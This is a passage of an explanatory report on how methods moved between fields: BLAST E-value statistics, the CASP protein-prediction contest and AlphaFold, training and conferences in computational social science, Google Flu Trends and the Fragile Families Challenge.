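BLAST, the sequence search described earlier, scores a match by adding points for pairs of letters that often line up in related proteins and subtracting points for pairs that rarely do. A high score suggests that two proteins have a common ancestor. But a database of a billion letters contains many chance resemblances, and the best of them will also score well. So a biologist can't interpret a score without knowing how high unrelated sequences would score.

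In 1990 Samuel Karlin and Stephen Altschul published a way to calculate this. NCBI's *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores*, a guide from the American centre that runs BLAST, explains their formula for the E-value, the expected number of chance matches scoring at least S:

E = K·m·n·e^(−λS)

As before, m and n are the lengths of the user's sequence and the database. K and λ (lambda) are constants that depend on the scoring system and on how common each letter is. Doubling either length doubles the number of places where an accidental match could occur, so it doubles E. Raising the score has a much larger effect. Reaching a score of 20 is like reaching 10 twice in a row, so E falls exponentially as the score rises, much as ten heads in a row are far less than half as likely as five.

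The raw score S means little without K and λ, and NCBI compares quoting one to giving a distance without saying whether it is in feet or light years. With BLAST's usual settings for proteins, a raw score of 100 is worth about 43 bits, but it is worth about 49 if the program may not leave gaps when it lines up the two sequences. The conversion to bits is

S′ = (λS − ln K) / ln 2

and substituting it into the first formula removes both constants, which leaves the short version given earlier:

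E = m·n·2^(−S′)

Suppose a biologist uses a protein of 250 residues (the amino acids that make up proteins) to search a database of a billion residues. Then m·n is 2.5 × 10^11. For a match of 50 bits, she divides by 2^50, or about 1.13 × 10^15, and gets an E-value of about 0.0002. For a match of 40 bits, she divides by 2^40, or about 1.10 × 10^12, and gets about 0.23. The chance of at least one accidental match that good is 1 − e^(−0.23), or about 20%, so she shouldn't build a project on that match.

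The biologist doesn't have to do any of this herself, because BLAST prints an E-value beside every match. Altschul also helped create BLAST, which came out in the same year as the theory. Getting a score without this check would take her extra work, whereas the invented laboratory earlier in this report saved work by dropping half of a personality questionnaire to avoid reverse scoring.

### How an E-value can still mislead

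Korf's class notes, *Local Alignment Statistics*, list the formula's unrealistic assumptions: the sequences are infinitely long, each letter is independent of the others, and the matches contain no gaps. BLAST's developers dealt with most of the consequences by shortening the lengths in the formula to allow for matches that would run off the end of a sequence, and by using simulations to estimate K and λ for matches with gaps.

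Repetitive stretches were a harder problem. According to NCBI, as many as a quarter of the residues in proteins lie in regions dominated by a few amino acids. Two such regions can score very highly just because they contain the same letters, in any order. The developers added a filter that removes these regions before the search.

Software can't do much to stop people from misreading its results. *Similarity searching II* (2018), a set of lecture slides from the University of Virginia, warns that E-values are poor measures of evolutionary distance. A long pair of distantly related proteins can easily have a lower E-value than a short pair that is nearly identical, because a longer match can accumulate a higher score. Even a very low E-value is evidence only of common ancestry, and related proteins often have different functions.

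Users also forget how many searches they have run. If a biologist searches with all 5,000 proteins of a bacterium and accepts every match with an E-value below 0.001, she should expect about five of those matches to occur by chance. BLAST gives the right E-value for each search, but she has to multiply it by the number of searches herself.

### Journals that required the data

BLAST would be useless without sequences to search. In the late 1980s, journals began requiring authors, as a condition of publication, to deposit new sequences in a public database such as GenBank and to print the entry's accession number in the paper.

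Structural biologists took longer to agree on a similar rule. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, opened in 1971, and deposits were voluntary at first. Journals later made deposit a condition of publication, but many let authors keep the atomic coordinates private for a year, giving those authors a head start on follow-up work. Leading journals ended that delay in the late 1990s.

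These rules let other researchers check a published structure. They also gave modellers data to learn from, and the archive now holds more than 200,000 structures. No bioinformatics department could have collected them all, and few biologists would have shared theirs just to help computer scientists.

### A round of CASP

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence of amino acids is quick, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take years. Modellers had long tried to predict the shape from the sequence, but they could adjust a program until it reproduced structures they had already seen, and then publish the result as a success.

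In 1994 John Moult and others started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to test prediction programs on protein structures that nobody outside the laboratory had seen. It has run every two years since.

A round starts when laboratories that have solved a structure, or are about to, send the organisers the sequence and agree to keep the structure out of papers, preprints and conference talks until the predictions are in. Laboratories that deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank can also tick a box to keep the entry on hold in the meantime. The organisers then publish the sequence. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, automatic servers usually have 72 hours to reply and teams that include people usually have two weeks. Each team may submit up to five models.

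Independent assessors compare the models with the laboratory's structure. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts of the contest they judge and tells competitors not to contact them. Assessors and competitors then meet to discuss the results, and a journal publishes papers in a special issue. Teams can't give a talk at the meeting unless they have submitted a description of their method, so even a team with a high score has to share its method to present there.

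The main score is GDT_TS. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains that assessors calculate the percentage of residues whose central carbon atom is within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true position, then average the four figures. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) A model with 60% of its residues within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8 scores 82.

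CASP depends on structures from biologists who have nothing to gain from the ranking. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries offered 103 structures for the 2024 round. CASP invites these biologists to co-author papers in the special issue, where some describe how well the models captured the features they care about. A model can score well and still be wrong about the part of a protein that matters to the people studying it, and they are well placed to notice.

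### AlphaFold

Progress was slow for over twenty years. Between the mid-1990s and 2016, predictions improved a little for moderately difficult proteins, but the hardest ones still could not be predicted well, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. Chen, in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, puts typical scores before 2020 in the 30s to 50s, a range that probably fits the harder proteins better than the easy ones. Moult told Chen that the contest was still useful in those years because it exposed "duds". Without clear evidence of failure, he said, researchers would have stuck for years with some ideas they were enthusiastic about.

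In 2018, competitors correctly predicted the overall fold of most proteins for the first time. In 2020, AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, achieved a median score of 92.4, meaning its predictions typically matched the measured structures about as closely as two laboratory measurements of the same protein match each other. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60.

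The assessors knew the AlphaFold2 team only as group 427. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* recounts that one assessor, Nick Grishin, told a meeting that the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". One laboratory was well placed to check, because it had X-ray data on a protein from a microbe's membrane but had failed for years to work out the structure, so there was no known answer to copy. Using AlphaFold2's model as a starting point, the laboratory solved the structure.

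Laboratory biologists, who had supplied the data and the tests, now benefited from the predictions. Crystallographers use predicted models to interpret their measurements, as that laboratory did. In the 2024 round, comparisons with predictions led an assessor to suggest possible improvements to three of the experimental structures. This exchange meets the report's test of traffic in both directions better than anything in cognitive science since the neural networks of the 1980s.

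Like BLAST, AlphaFold comes with a check on its output, an estimate of how accurate its model is at each residue. CASP has tested such estimates for years. In 2024 the organisers gave competitors about 8,040 models of each protein in a set and asked them to pick the best. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found that the models chosen by AlphaFold2's own estimates typically scored about 0.02 below the best available on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 below for the best independent methods. A biologist can therefore see which parts of a model to distrust without knowing how the network works.

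It is harder to say how much credit CASP deserves. DeepMind had money, computing power and a public archive to train on, and academic groups had already worked out how to get clues about structure from the evolution of related proteins. But DeepMind also needed a problem on which success would be obvious, and Moult says in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* that the company chose protein structure because it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. Without CASP, a technology company that claimed to have solved a fifty-year-old problem in biology would have faced years of argument.

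### CASP in 2024 and 2026

The 2024 round drew 110 research groups and more than 128,000 submissions. Predictions for single proteins were hardly better than in 2022, mostly because many already matched the laboratory structures about as well as the measurements allowed. For complexes of several proteins, the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

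Predictions for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, were poor unless a similar structure was already known, and AI methods did no better than older ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably a shortage of examples, since the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. If they are right, AlphaFold's success depended heavily on decades of deposited protein structures, and a field without a comparable archive shouldn't expect a contest to produce the same result.

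For the 2026 round, the organisers looked for harder targets, such as antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise, and advised laboratories that a protein AlphaFold3 could already model well was probably too easy. CASP (2026) lists 269 registered groups. DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team by then, but other researchers had built their own versions of the program. The results came out around a conference in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their models. The news came from the supercomputer centre itself, and the assessors' papers will give a fuller picture.

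CASP's funding is less secure than its reputation. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a grant record, shows an award of $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year and an end date of 31 May 2025. Even so, the 2026 round went ahead. CASP's website still names NIGMS, the NIH institute for basic research, as its sponsor, though that line may be left over from the old grant. Moult still chairs the contest, and Krzysztof Fidelis, another founder, helps organise it. CASP has become routine after 32 years, but it has not yet run without its founders.

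### Who came to the conferences

Bioinformatics also had its own conferences. Intelligent Systems for Molecular Biology (ISMB) began in 1993 among AI researchers who had become interested in biology. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which had probably helped draw computer scientists away from cognitive science, published ISMB's early proceedings. The International Society for Computational Biology grew out of the conference and still runs it. Research in Computational Molecular Biology (RECOMB) followed in 1997 and appealed more to mathematicians and computer scientists who design algorithms.

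Both conferences gave authors reviewers who could follow an algorithm and knew some basic biology. Laboratory biologists had less reason to attend, because they earn credit mainly from journal papers. A biologist who spent months on an ISMB submission would have had little to show a promotion committee. The general impression, which is not based on a count, is that people who build methods have always been the core of both audiences.

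Specialist journals had a similar readership. *Computer Applications in the Biosciences* started in 1985 and became *Bioinformatics* in 1998, and the *Journal of Computational Biology* started in 1994. They were good places to publish a better algorithm, but biologists looking for a tool were more likely to find it in a journal they already read. BLAST appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, and a major update appeared in *Nucleic Acids Research*. So the methods reached biologists largely because computational researchers published in journals that biologists read. The editors of *Cognitive Science*, by contrast, waited for anthropologists to submit papers, and few did.

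Structural biology mixed the two groups better because CASP couldn't run without laboratories. In 2026, ISCB held its structural bioinformatics meeting, *3DBioInfo 2026*, in Rome the week before CASP's conference there, which at least made it easy to attend both.

Even a prestigious biology journal may publish a method without the code needed to check it. *Nature* published the AlphaFold3 paper without its code in May 2024, and researchers protested in an open letter that the journal had failed to enforce its own written policy. DeepMind released the code later that year and made the trained model available for academic use. Requiring sequence deposit works better because an editor can quickly see whether a paper has an accession number. Checking that code is complete and runs takes much longer, and an editor who wants to publish a famous paper has a reason not to insist on it.

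### What a blind test can't score

CASP works because a laboratory can measure the right answer and competitors accept it. Even in structural biology this isn't always true. Many proteins and RNA molecules switch between shapes, and a laboratory may have observed only some of them. In 2024 the closest prediction for one piece of RNA from HIV fell between the two shapes that experimenters had observed. The assessors' scoring could not distinguish a wrong prediction from a real shape that nobody had seen yet.

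Contest organisers can sometimes produce the answers themselves by running experiments. For the Virtual Cell Challenge, which started in 2025, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reduced the activity of genes in human cells and measured the effects. It gave competitors the results for 150 genes to train on, used 50 for a live leaderboard and kept 100 hidden for the final ranking, because competitors can learn to tune their models to a leaderboard they check every day. In Adaptyv's *Protein Design Competition*, held in autumn 2026, the entries are newly designed proteins with no known answers, so the company makes the proteins and measures them. It expected to test more than 5,000. Sociologists have also tried a prediction contest, on children's lives.

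Some questions in AI alignment research would suit this format. For example, teams could predict which of two arguments will persuade a human judge, and an experimenter could then run the debates to check. But nobody can provide a sealed answer to the question of what people would want if they thought about it for longer. A contest on that question would have to score something easier to measure, such as what people say after an hour's discussion, and competitors would soon become very good at predicting that instead.

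Scoring has shaped structural biology too. Most methods in the 2024 round used some version of AlphaFold, often with more computing or better-prepared input, and the best usually beat AlphaFold alone only slightly. Refining AlphaFold is a sensible way to win a contest but may not be the best way to find its successor, although the two most promising approaches in that round, for antibodies and RNA, combined AlphaFold with older physics-based methods.

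The cut-off for success is a choice as well. Modellers who predict how a drug molecule sits in a protein conventionally count any prediction within 2.5 ångströms as correct. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist deciding which compound to make next would be happy with that, and think 1 ångström is more realistic. About half of AlphaFold3's predictions in the 2024 round met the 1 ångström cut-off.

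## Computational social science: summer institutes, degrees and conferences

Social scientists who want to work with digital data have mostly taken an ordinary degree and added a short course. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, reports in *Atmosphere where students live their science* that by 2012 it had run a graduate workshop on modelling societies by computer for 18 years. In 2017, the sociologists Matthew Salganik of Princeton and Chris Bail of Duke started a much larger programme, the Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science (SICSS).

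The institutes are for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior faculty from social science or data science. Participants pay no tuition, and many sites cover some or all of their travel and lodging, according to the Social Science Research Council's *The Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science*. The two early sponsors were the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social research, and the Sloan Foundation, which had already paid for training in cognitive science and bioinformatics.

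### The two-week programme

To choose the 2018 participants, Salganik and Bail each read every application and ranked a top 30. They spent most of a phone call discussing people who were on only one list, and considered the make-up of the whole group as well as each applicant's merits. They describe this in the *Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science 2018 Post-mortem* (2018), one of a series of reports in which organisers explain what went wrong and what they will change. Participants with little coding experience could take free online lessons before the institute started.

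The SICSS timetable for Duke that year began with research ethics on the first Monday. Tuesday's lectures covered digital traces (the records people leave when they use phones and websites) and how to collect them. Wednesday was for text analysis and Thursday for surveys. On Friday participants tried mass collaboration through the Fragile Families Challenge, the contest to predict children's lives, and on Saturday morning they heard about experiments. Most days ran from lectures to a group exercise, a visiting speaker and dinner, and someone described the program as a lot to take in.

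Thursday's timetable allowed half an hour for sampling, including the difference between probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, and other kinds. Topic models, which sort texts by theme, got an hour. Sessions this short can teach participants that a problem exists and where to read about it, but someone who has never designed a survey won't be able to design a good one afterwards.

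On the second Monday, participants formed teams through what Bail calls "research speed dating". They listed research interests and marked each one 1 if it appealed to them and 0 if it didn't. A clustering program used the marks to sort participants into groups with similar interests, and then into groups with interests as different as possible. Each group had half an hour to think of projects. Everyone then signed up for a project from the combined list, worked on it all week and presented it on Friday.

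Teams could span several disciplines and countries. A political scientist from the United States, an economist working in Switzerland and a law professor from the Netherlands studied how Airbnb users behaved after the company introduced an anti-discrimination policy, though none of the three came from a computer science department. Salganik says in Princeton University's *Summer institute advances social science in the digital age* that participants often learn much more from each other than from the organisers, which would make the choice of participants important.

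### What the organisers changed

In 2018 some projects struggled to start or got stuck, often because people from different fields didn't understand each other's goals. Salganik and Bail tried turning disagreements into research questions. For example, they suggested using both Yelp and Google Places data and comparing the results when one person wanted Yelp and another preferred Google Places. They also told participants to treat the week as a learning experience and, as a last resort, to switch teams.

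The following year they stopped encouraging every team to produce something tangible by the end of the week. According to the *Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science 2019 Post-mortem* (2019), a team could aim for a publishable paper, a dataset or software for others to use, or simply new skills. They also made it quick and easy to get grants of a few hundred dollars, which had taken up too much of participants' time in 2018.

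Salganik and Bail were also lecturing less each year and leaving more time for group exercises. They had assigned people to groups at random, but in 2019 they made sure each group had a mix of experience with the day's topic. They still saw no easy way to teach people with such different backgrounds. They also hadn't settled who should approve research on human subjects when a team designs a study on Monday and wants to run it by Wednesday. The organisers could advise on ethics but couldn't act as a university's review board.

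Former participants run most of the sites. These partner sites grew in number from seven in 2018 to 31 in 2022. The organisers put slides, code and lecture videos online for free, so a new site can begin with a complete course. Bamberg's organisers taught most of their course in person and repeatedly paused the videos to ask questions, which participants liked.

Providing free materials doesn't ensure that participants use them. SICSS's *A collection of post-mortems* (2022) describes an online site in Poland that focused on law. The organisers sent about 15,000 emails and got 50 applications. Around 20 people started and 15 finished. Most struggled with the basics of R, a programming language for statistics, and completed one to three of the five tasks in an exercise. Everyone admitted neglecting the boot camp that would have prepared them.

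The organisers added optional workshops on Orange, a program that lets users analyse data without writing code. About 70% of participants attended, and most used it in their projects, but the organisers later decided that this was "the wrong way to go". They thought some of the analyses were poor. Even so, 92% of those who answered a survey said they would definitely explore computational methods further. Someone who is enthusiastic about a method but can't plan an analysis is quite likely to use it badly.

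### Counting participants and measuring effects

Since 2017 the institutes have raised over $1.5 million for sites at 53 locations, with more than 2,200 participants from 500 universities and 150 academic fields. These are the organisers' own figures, from SICSS's *The Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science*. That is roughly $700 per participant, though host universities also contributed staff, rooms and sometimes funding. The total would have paid for about 15 of the two-year Sloan–DOE fellowships that moved scientists into biology.

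The 150 fields are hard to interpret without knowing how many people came from each. One site, run online by universities in Graz and Aachen, published a breakdown for 2022. Of the 40 people it admitted, seven came from political science, six from computer science, five from psychology, four from computational social science and the rest from various other subjects. At that ratio, a group of six would typically have had only one computer scientist.

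The organisers say participants have created over 100 projects, and several from the first year led to journal articles. In 2021 the Social Science Research Council gave grants to 25 teams of participants. But there appears to be no controlled evaluation of whether the institutes changed anyone's research or career. The people admitted were already promising, and many would have published anyway.

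EITM (Empirical Implications of Theoretical Models), a summer programme in political science, tried harder to measure its effect. Its evaluation, which covers 2002 to 2016, acknowledges that this effect is hard to see in students' CVs because the programme chose them for their potential. Former students were therefore asked how their careers would have gone without it. Over 90% said it had an important effect, and about half said it led to a new collaboration that produced tangible results. Few people can say with much confidence how their career would otherwise have gone, but they can remember where they met a co-author. The second figure is therefore more believable, although it is evidence only about contacts.

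SICSS could get better evidence of its effects with little extra work. Salganik and Bail each ranked the applicants, and some applicants made only one of their top-30 lists. They could have admitted people from this group by lottery and, five years later, compared those admitted with those rejected. One site would have too few such applicants for a firm answer, but thirty sites over several years might have enough.

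### Teaching when AI can write the code

In *The Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science with Chris Bail*, a podcast from ODISSEI, the Dutch national infrastructure for social science, Bail calls participants' own projects the heart of the programme because they let people experiment and learn from failure. Every site went online during COVID, and he draws on that experience to ask what teaching means in the age of large language models.

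Learning to write code used to take up much of the first week. Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, notes that in 2022 a researcher with a dataset and an analysis plan still had to know how to load the data into a statistics package, clean them and express the plan in code. AI agents can now do this work. Early in 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists and found that 20% used coding agents more than once a week (*Coding agents in the social sciences*, 2026). The figure was 39% for economists but only 4% to 6% in education, communication and public health. Anthropic sells the agent that most of them used, and it recruited respondents for a study that offered access to that agent, so the true rates were probably lower at the time, though they have probably risen since.

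Many of the Polish participants' errors were typing mistakes, which an agent would have prevented. They also misunderstood how their data were organised and started writing code without a plan. An agent can make those problems harder to notice, because it will produce a tidy table anyway. This seems a good reason to spend the time an agent saves on sampling, measurement and research design.

Some of the newer courses focus on AI systems. Columbia started a *Summer Academy on Large Language Models for Social Science* in 2026, with 15 to 20 places for people with limited coding experience. The SICSS site at Stanford treated AI systems as both a research subject and a research tool, and CASBS, another Stanford centre, launched a one-week institute, which it advertised in its *Call for Applications 2026*. The SICSS site at UCLA chose causal inference as its theme and planned to cut its programme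 to one week to suit participants' travel and budgets. One week leaves little time for the projects that Bail considers most important.

### Degrees for social scientists and for computer scientists

Some universities offer computational social science as an addition to a doctorate in another subject. UC Davis' *Computational Social Science DE* describes one in which students who can already code learn social theory, while social scientists learn methods such as machine learning and simulation.

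Full degrees give students much more time. The table compares a master's described in the University of Chicago's *MACSS General Curriculum* with a doctorate in computational and data sciences at Washington University in St. Louis.

| | Chicago master's | Washington University doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two years and 18 courses | 72 credit hours, including at least 36 of courses and 24 of dissertation research |
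| Computing | Three programming courses, one in machine learning and three advanced options | Two courses in machine learning and one in preparing data |
| Social science | Six graduate electives | Two statistics courses from political science or psychology, and usually three or more courses in one field |
| Research practice | A research design course, a weekly workshop and a thesis of 30 to 70 pages | Two seminars, at least two research rotations and a dissertation |
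| Supervision | A faculty member supervises the thesis | An advisory committee of at least two faculty, preferably from different tracks |

Chicago mainly teaches computing to social scientists. Students new to programming take a slower version of the course than experienced programmers do. Students who fail the statistics placement exam take an introductory course in place of a social science elective. The programme's two faculty directors are a sociologist and a psychologist, and only five of the 48 affiliated faculty named in the University of Chicago's *MA in Computational Social Science* are computer scientists.

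The university has since opened a centre for the field, and says in *Introducing C3S2* that it wants to produce "researchers rather than technicians". Many bioinformaticians in British universities would have welcomed that aim. The required research design course fits it, since each student has to find a question that refers to social theory and needs serious computing. But no required course is specifically about running surveys, interviews or fieldwork. Students can learn these methods in electives, but they could also graduate having only analysed data that other people collected.

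At Washington University, all students take statistics courses from political science or psychology and machine learning courses from computing departments. They therefore learn to test a model on data it hasn't seen, as machine learning researchers do, and to consider who is missing from the data, as political scientists do. The data course also covers bias that comes from how researchers collect information. Even students who specialise in computational methods must take two courses in a social science area. Of the programmes described here, this one looks best suited to exchanging methods between fields, although advisers from different tracks are preferred but not required.

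Carnegie Mellon's doctorate in societal computing instead aims to train computer scientists who understand the society their technology will enter. The university's *Ph.D. Program in Computation, Organizations and Society* describes a similar doctorate with a curriculum "rooted heavily in computer science" and teachers drawn mainly from that field. In the version offered jointly with the University of Lisbon, each student has at least two advisers, one in each country. But the Lisbon degree is in computer science or electrical engineering, according to CMU Portugal's *Ph.D. in Societal Computing*, so both advisers may well be engineers.

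Comparing what graduates of these programmes go on to do would be more informative than comparing their courses, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Two conferences and two ideas of publication

The field's conferences have to suit researchers whose employers disagree about how much a conference paper counts. The International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM) belongs to AAAI, the AI society that published the early proceedings of bioinformatics' ISMB conference. AAAI calls ICWSM's proceedings an "archival record", so a paper there is a finished publication. This suits computer scientists, who get credit for conference papers, but it can hurt a sociologist because her department wants journal articles and most journals won't take a paper that has already appeared in full.

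In 2013 ICWSM introduced a separate track for social science and "sociophysics", which applies ideas from physics to society. ConfIDent's *ICWSM 2018* explains that authors in this track submitted a complete paper and gave a full presentation, but the proceedings printed only an abstract. Reviewers could therefore read the whole argument, and authors could still send the paper to a journal. The conference also rejects papers without review if they lack a statement about ethics and wider effects, according to its entry in CORE's conference rankings.

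The International Conference on Computational Social Science (IC2S2) has no archival proceedings. Authors submit up to two pages, plus figures and tables, and reviewers don't see their names. The work can be unfinished or already published. According to IC2S2's *Submit Abstract*, successful authors give a talk of about six minutes, give a talk of about 15 minutes or present a poster. These rules make it easy for almost anyone to attend, which helps meet the needs of a field with members in many departments. But reviewers can't learn much from two pages about whether the sample is sensible or whether a measure of, say, political anger measures anger. ICWSM's social science track gives reviewers a far better chance of catching such mistakes, if they know enough about both fields to look for them.

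The twelfth IC2S2, in July 2026, drew "hundreds" of people to Burlington, according to the University of Vermont's *SOCKS and the IC2S2 Come to Burlington, VT!* (2026). The Social Science Research Council's *12th International Conference on Computational Social Science (IC2S2)* lists sociology, economics, political science, psychology and computer science among the disciplines it brings together. Neither source gives numbers for each discipline. Psychologists' growing share of the journal *Cognitive Science* was discovered only because someone counted the authors. IC2S2 could count its attendees by discipline if it asked for their home department at registration.

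Some organisers now let authors choose whether to publish in the conference proceedings. According to LCDS, Oxford's demographic research centre, the ICSC conference held in Oxford in September 2026 accepted full papers for optional proceedings, abstracts of unfinished work and papers already published elsewhere. This works well for a computer scientist and a sociologist who bring separate papers, but if they have written one together, they still have to decide which of them will get full credit for it in their own field.

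## Computational social science: when borrowed methods worked and when they failed

### Google Flu Trends

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, asks nearly 3,000 healthcare providers what share of their patients have flu-like symptoms, but its figures come out a week or two late. In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the same share from people's Google searches. Its estimates were ready about a day after each week ended.

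Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explain how they chose the searches. They took 50 million of the most common searches in the United States and worked out each one's share of all searches, week by week. For every search, in each of nine regions, they then fitted the equation

logit(I) = α·logit(Q) + ε

Here I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the search's share of all searches, α is a number chosen to fit the data and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the estimates between 0 and 100%. That made 450 million models. A program ranked the searches by how closely they followed the flu, and the team found that adding together the top 45 worked best. On 42 weeks of data they had set aside, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

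The researchers borrowed machine learning's standard check, testing on held-out data, along with the method. But the held-out weeks covered only one more ordinary flu season, and many things besides flu recur every winter. Searches about high school basketball were among the top 100 matches. With 50 million candidate searches and only 1,152 data points to match, some were bound to fit well by chance.

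Google Flu Trends largely missed the flu pandemic that began in spring 2009, outside the usual season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that it picked up about 3% of the extra doctor visits nationally. In New York City, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits in the worst week, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

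Google's engineers rebuilt the model, increasing the number of search variables from 45 to about 160, according to *Psychological AI*. The new version erred in the other direction, putting flu-like illness at 10.6% of doctor visits at the peak of the 2012–13 season, when the CDC's figure was 6.1%. Yet Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.90 between the two series that season. This R² measures how closely two series rise and fall together, so it stays high even if one is always nearly double the other.

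Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, consider a 2014 paper by the political scientist David Lazer and his colleagues the most comprehensive and most cited study of these errors. Lazer's team found that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They partly blamed "big data hubris", the assumption that a very large dataset can replace ordinary data collection. Simply projecting forward from the CDC's slightly old figures gave an average error about a third smaller than Google's. Combining the CDC figures with Google's estimates cut Google's error by more than half. Forecasting courses teach students to compare a new method with a simple one, so training could have prevented this part of the failure.

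Lazer's team also blamed changes to the search engine. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes may have produced extra flu searches from people who didn't have flu. Training would have helped less with this problem, at least for outsiders, because Google never published its 45 search terms and nobody else could check which of them had drifted.

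Kandula and Shaman are more forgiving, noting that the CDC's first figures are also incomplete and that the CDC revises them for weeks. When they corrected each Google estimate using the previous three weeks of data from both sources, its mean squared error fell by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures. The searches evidently contained useful information about flu, and Google could have avoided the worst errors with a routine correction.

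Five of the original paper's six authors worked at Google and the sixth at the CDC, but one of the Google authors, Larry Brilliant, was a doctor who had helped the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. The team had also written that their system was not meant to replace traditional surveillance. So it's hard to blame the failure on a lack of contact between engineers and epidemiologists. The project seems to have lacked someone whose job was to keep comparing its estimates with the doctors' reports after the launch. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

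### The Fragile Families Challenge

Google's team scored its own predictions. The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge instead withheld the answers from entrants, much as CASP's organisers do with protein structures. Some participants in the first summer institutes also worked on the challenge.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, which used data from a study that had followed thousands of families since the birth of a child in a large American city around 2000. Competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's first nine years. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken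 part in job training.

Competitors saw the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers split the rest between a public leaderboard and a final test set that nobody saw until the end. They scored each set of predictions with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. This version of R² does penalise predictions that are too high or too low. Perfect predictions score 1, and someone who predicts the average for every family scores 0.

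Valid entries came from 160 teams. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for everyone.

The organisers also tried a simple model with four variables chosen by a subject expert. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome being predicted, or a similar measure, at age nine. The best entries were only slightly better than this model, and many were worse. The teams used a wide range of techniques, but their predictions were much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

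A reanalysis, *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, warns against comparing the R² values of different outcomes, because scores for rare and common events are hard to compare. About 6% of families had been evicted, for example, while 23% of caregivers had taken part in job training. The problem makes it harder to rank outcomes by how well they were predicted, but it doesn't make the predictions any more accurate.

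Sociologists had published more than 750 papers using these data, and presumably believed they had learned something about how children's lives turn out. Salganik and colleagues offer three ways to reconcile this with the poor predictions. Perhaps sociologists understand much less than they thought. Perhaps prediction is the wrong test, since someone can accurately describe the wealth gap between black and white Americans without being able to predict one person's wealth. Or perhaps the existing theories are right but don't explain why individual lives are so unpredictable. The contest doesn't show which is right, but it made the question hard to avoid, because no single team's incompetence could explain the result.

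#### Asking the families

Some of the same researchers then went to ask the families what had happened. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, first divide the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is how far the model's prediction is from the true average for those people. A better algorithm can reduce only learning error.

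They used the winning model to choose 40 families, favouring children whose grades were much better or worse than it had predicted. The main interviewer for each family didn't know the predicted or actual grades, so she couldn't steer the conversation towards an explanation. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had been working in the basement, where he played video games. His mother stopped this and his grades recovered. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when her mother couldn't.

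No survey at age nine could have recorded the basement. The survey could have asked about the neighbour, but the interviews didn't reveal a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Other kinds of data might help more. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 could predict their education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments.

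This contest is one of the best examples of methodological exchange in computational social science. It combined a hidden test set, an idea from machine learning, with a simple benchmark from someone who knew the subject. Sociologists ran it with help from computer scientists, and the results gave the interviewers a reason to visit those 40 families in particular. The contest was possible because the study belonged to researchers, who could hold back a wave of data before its general release.

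### Data leakage and civil wars

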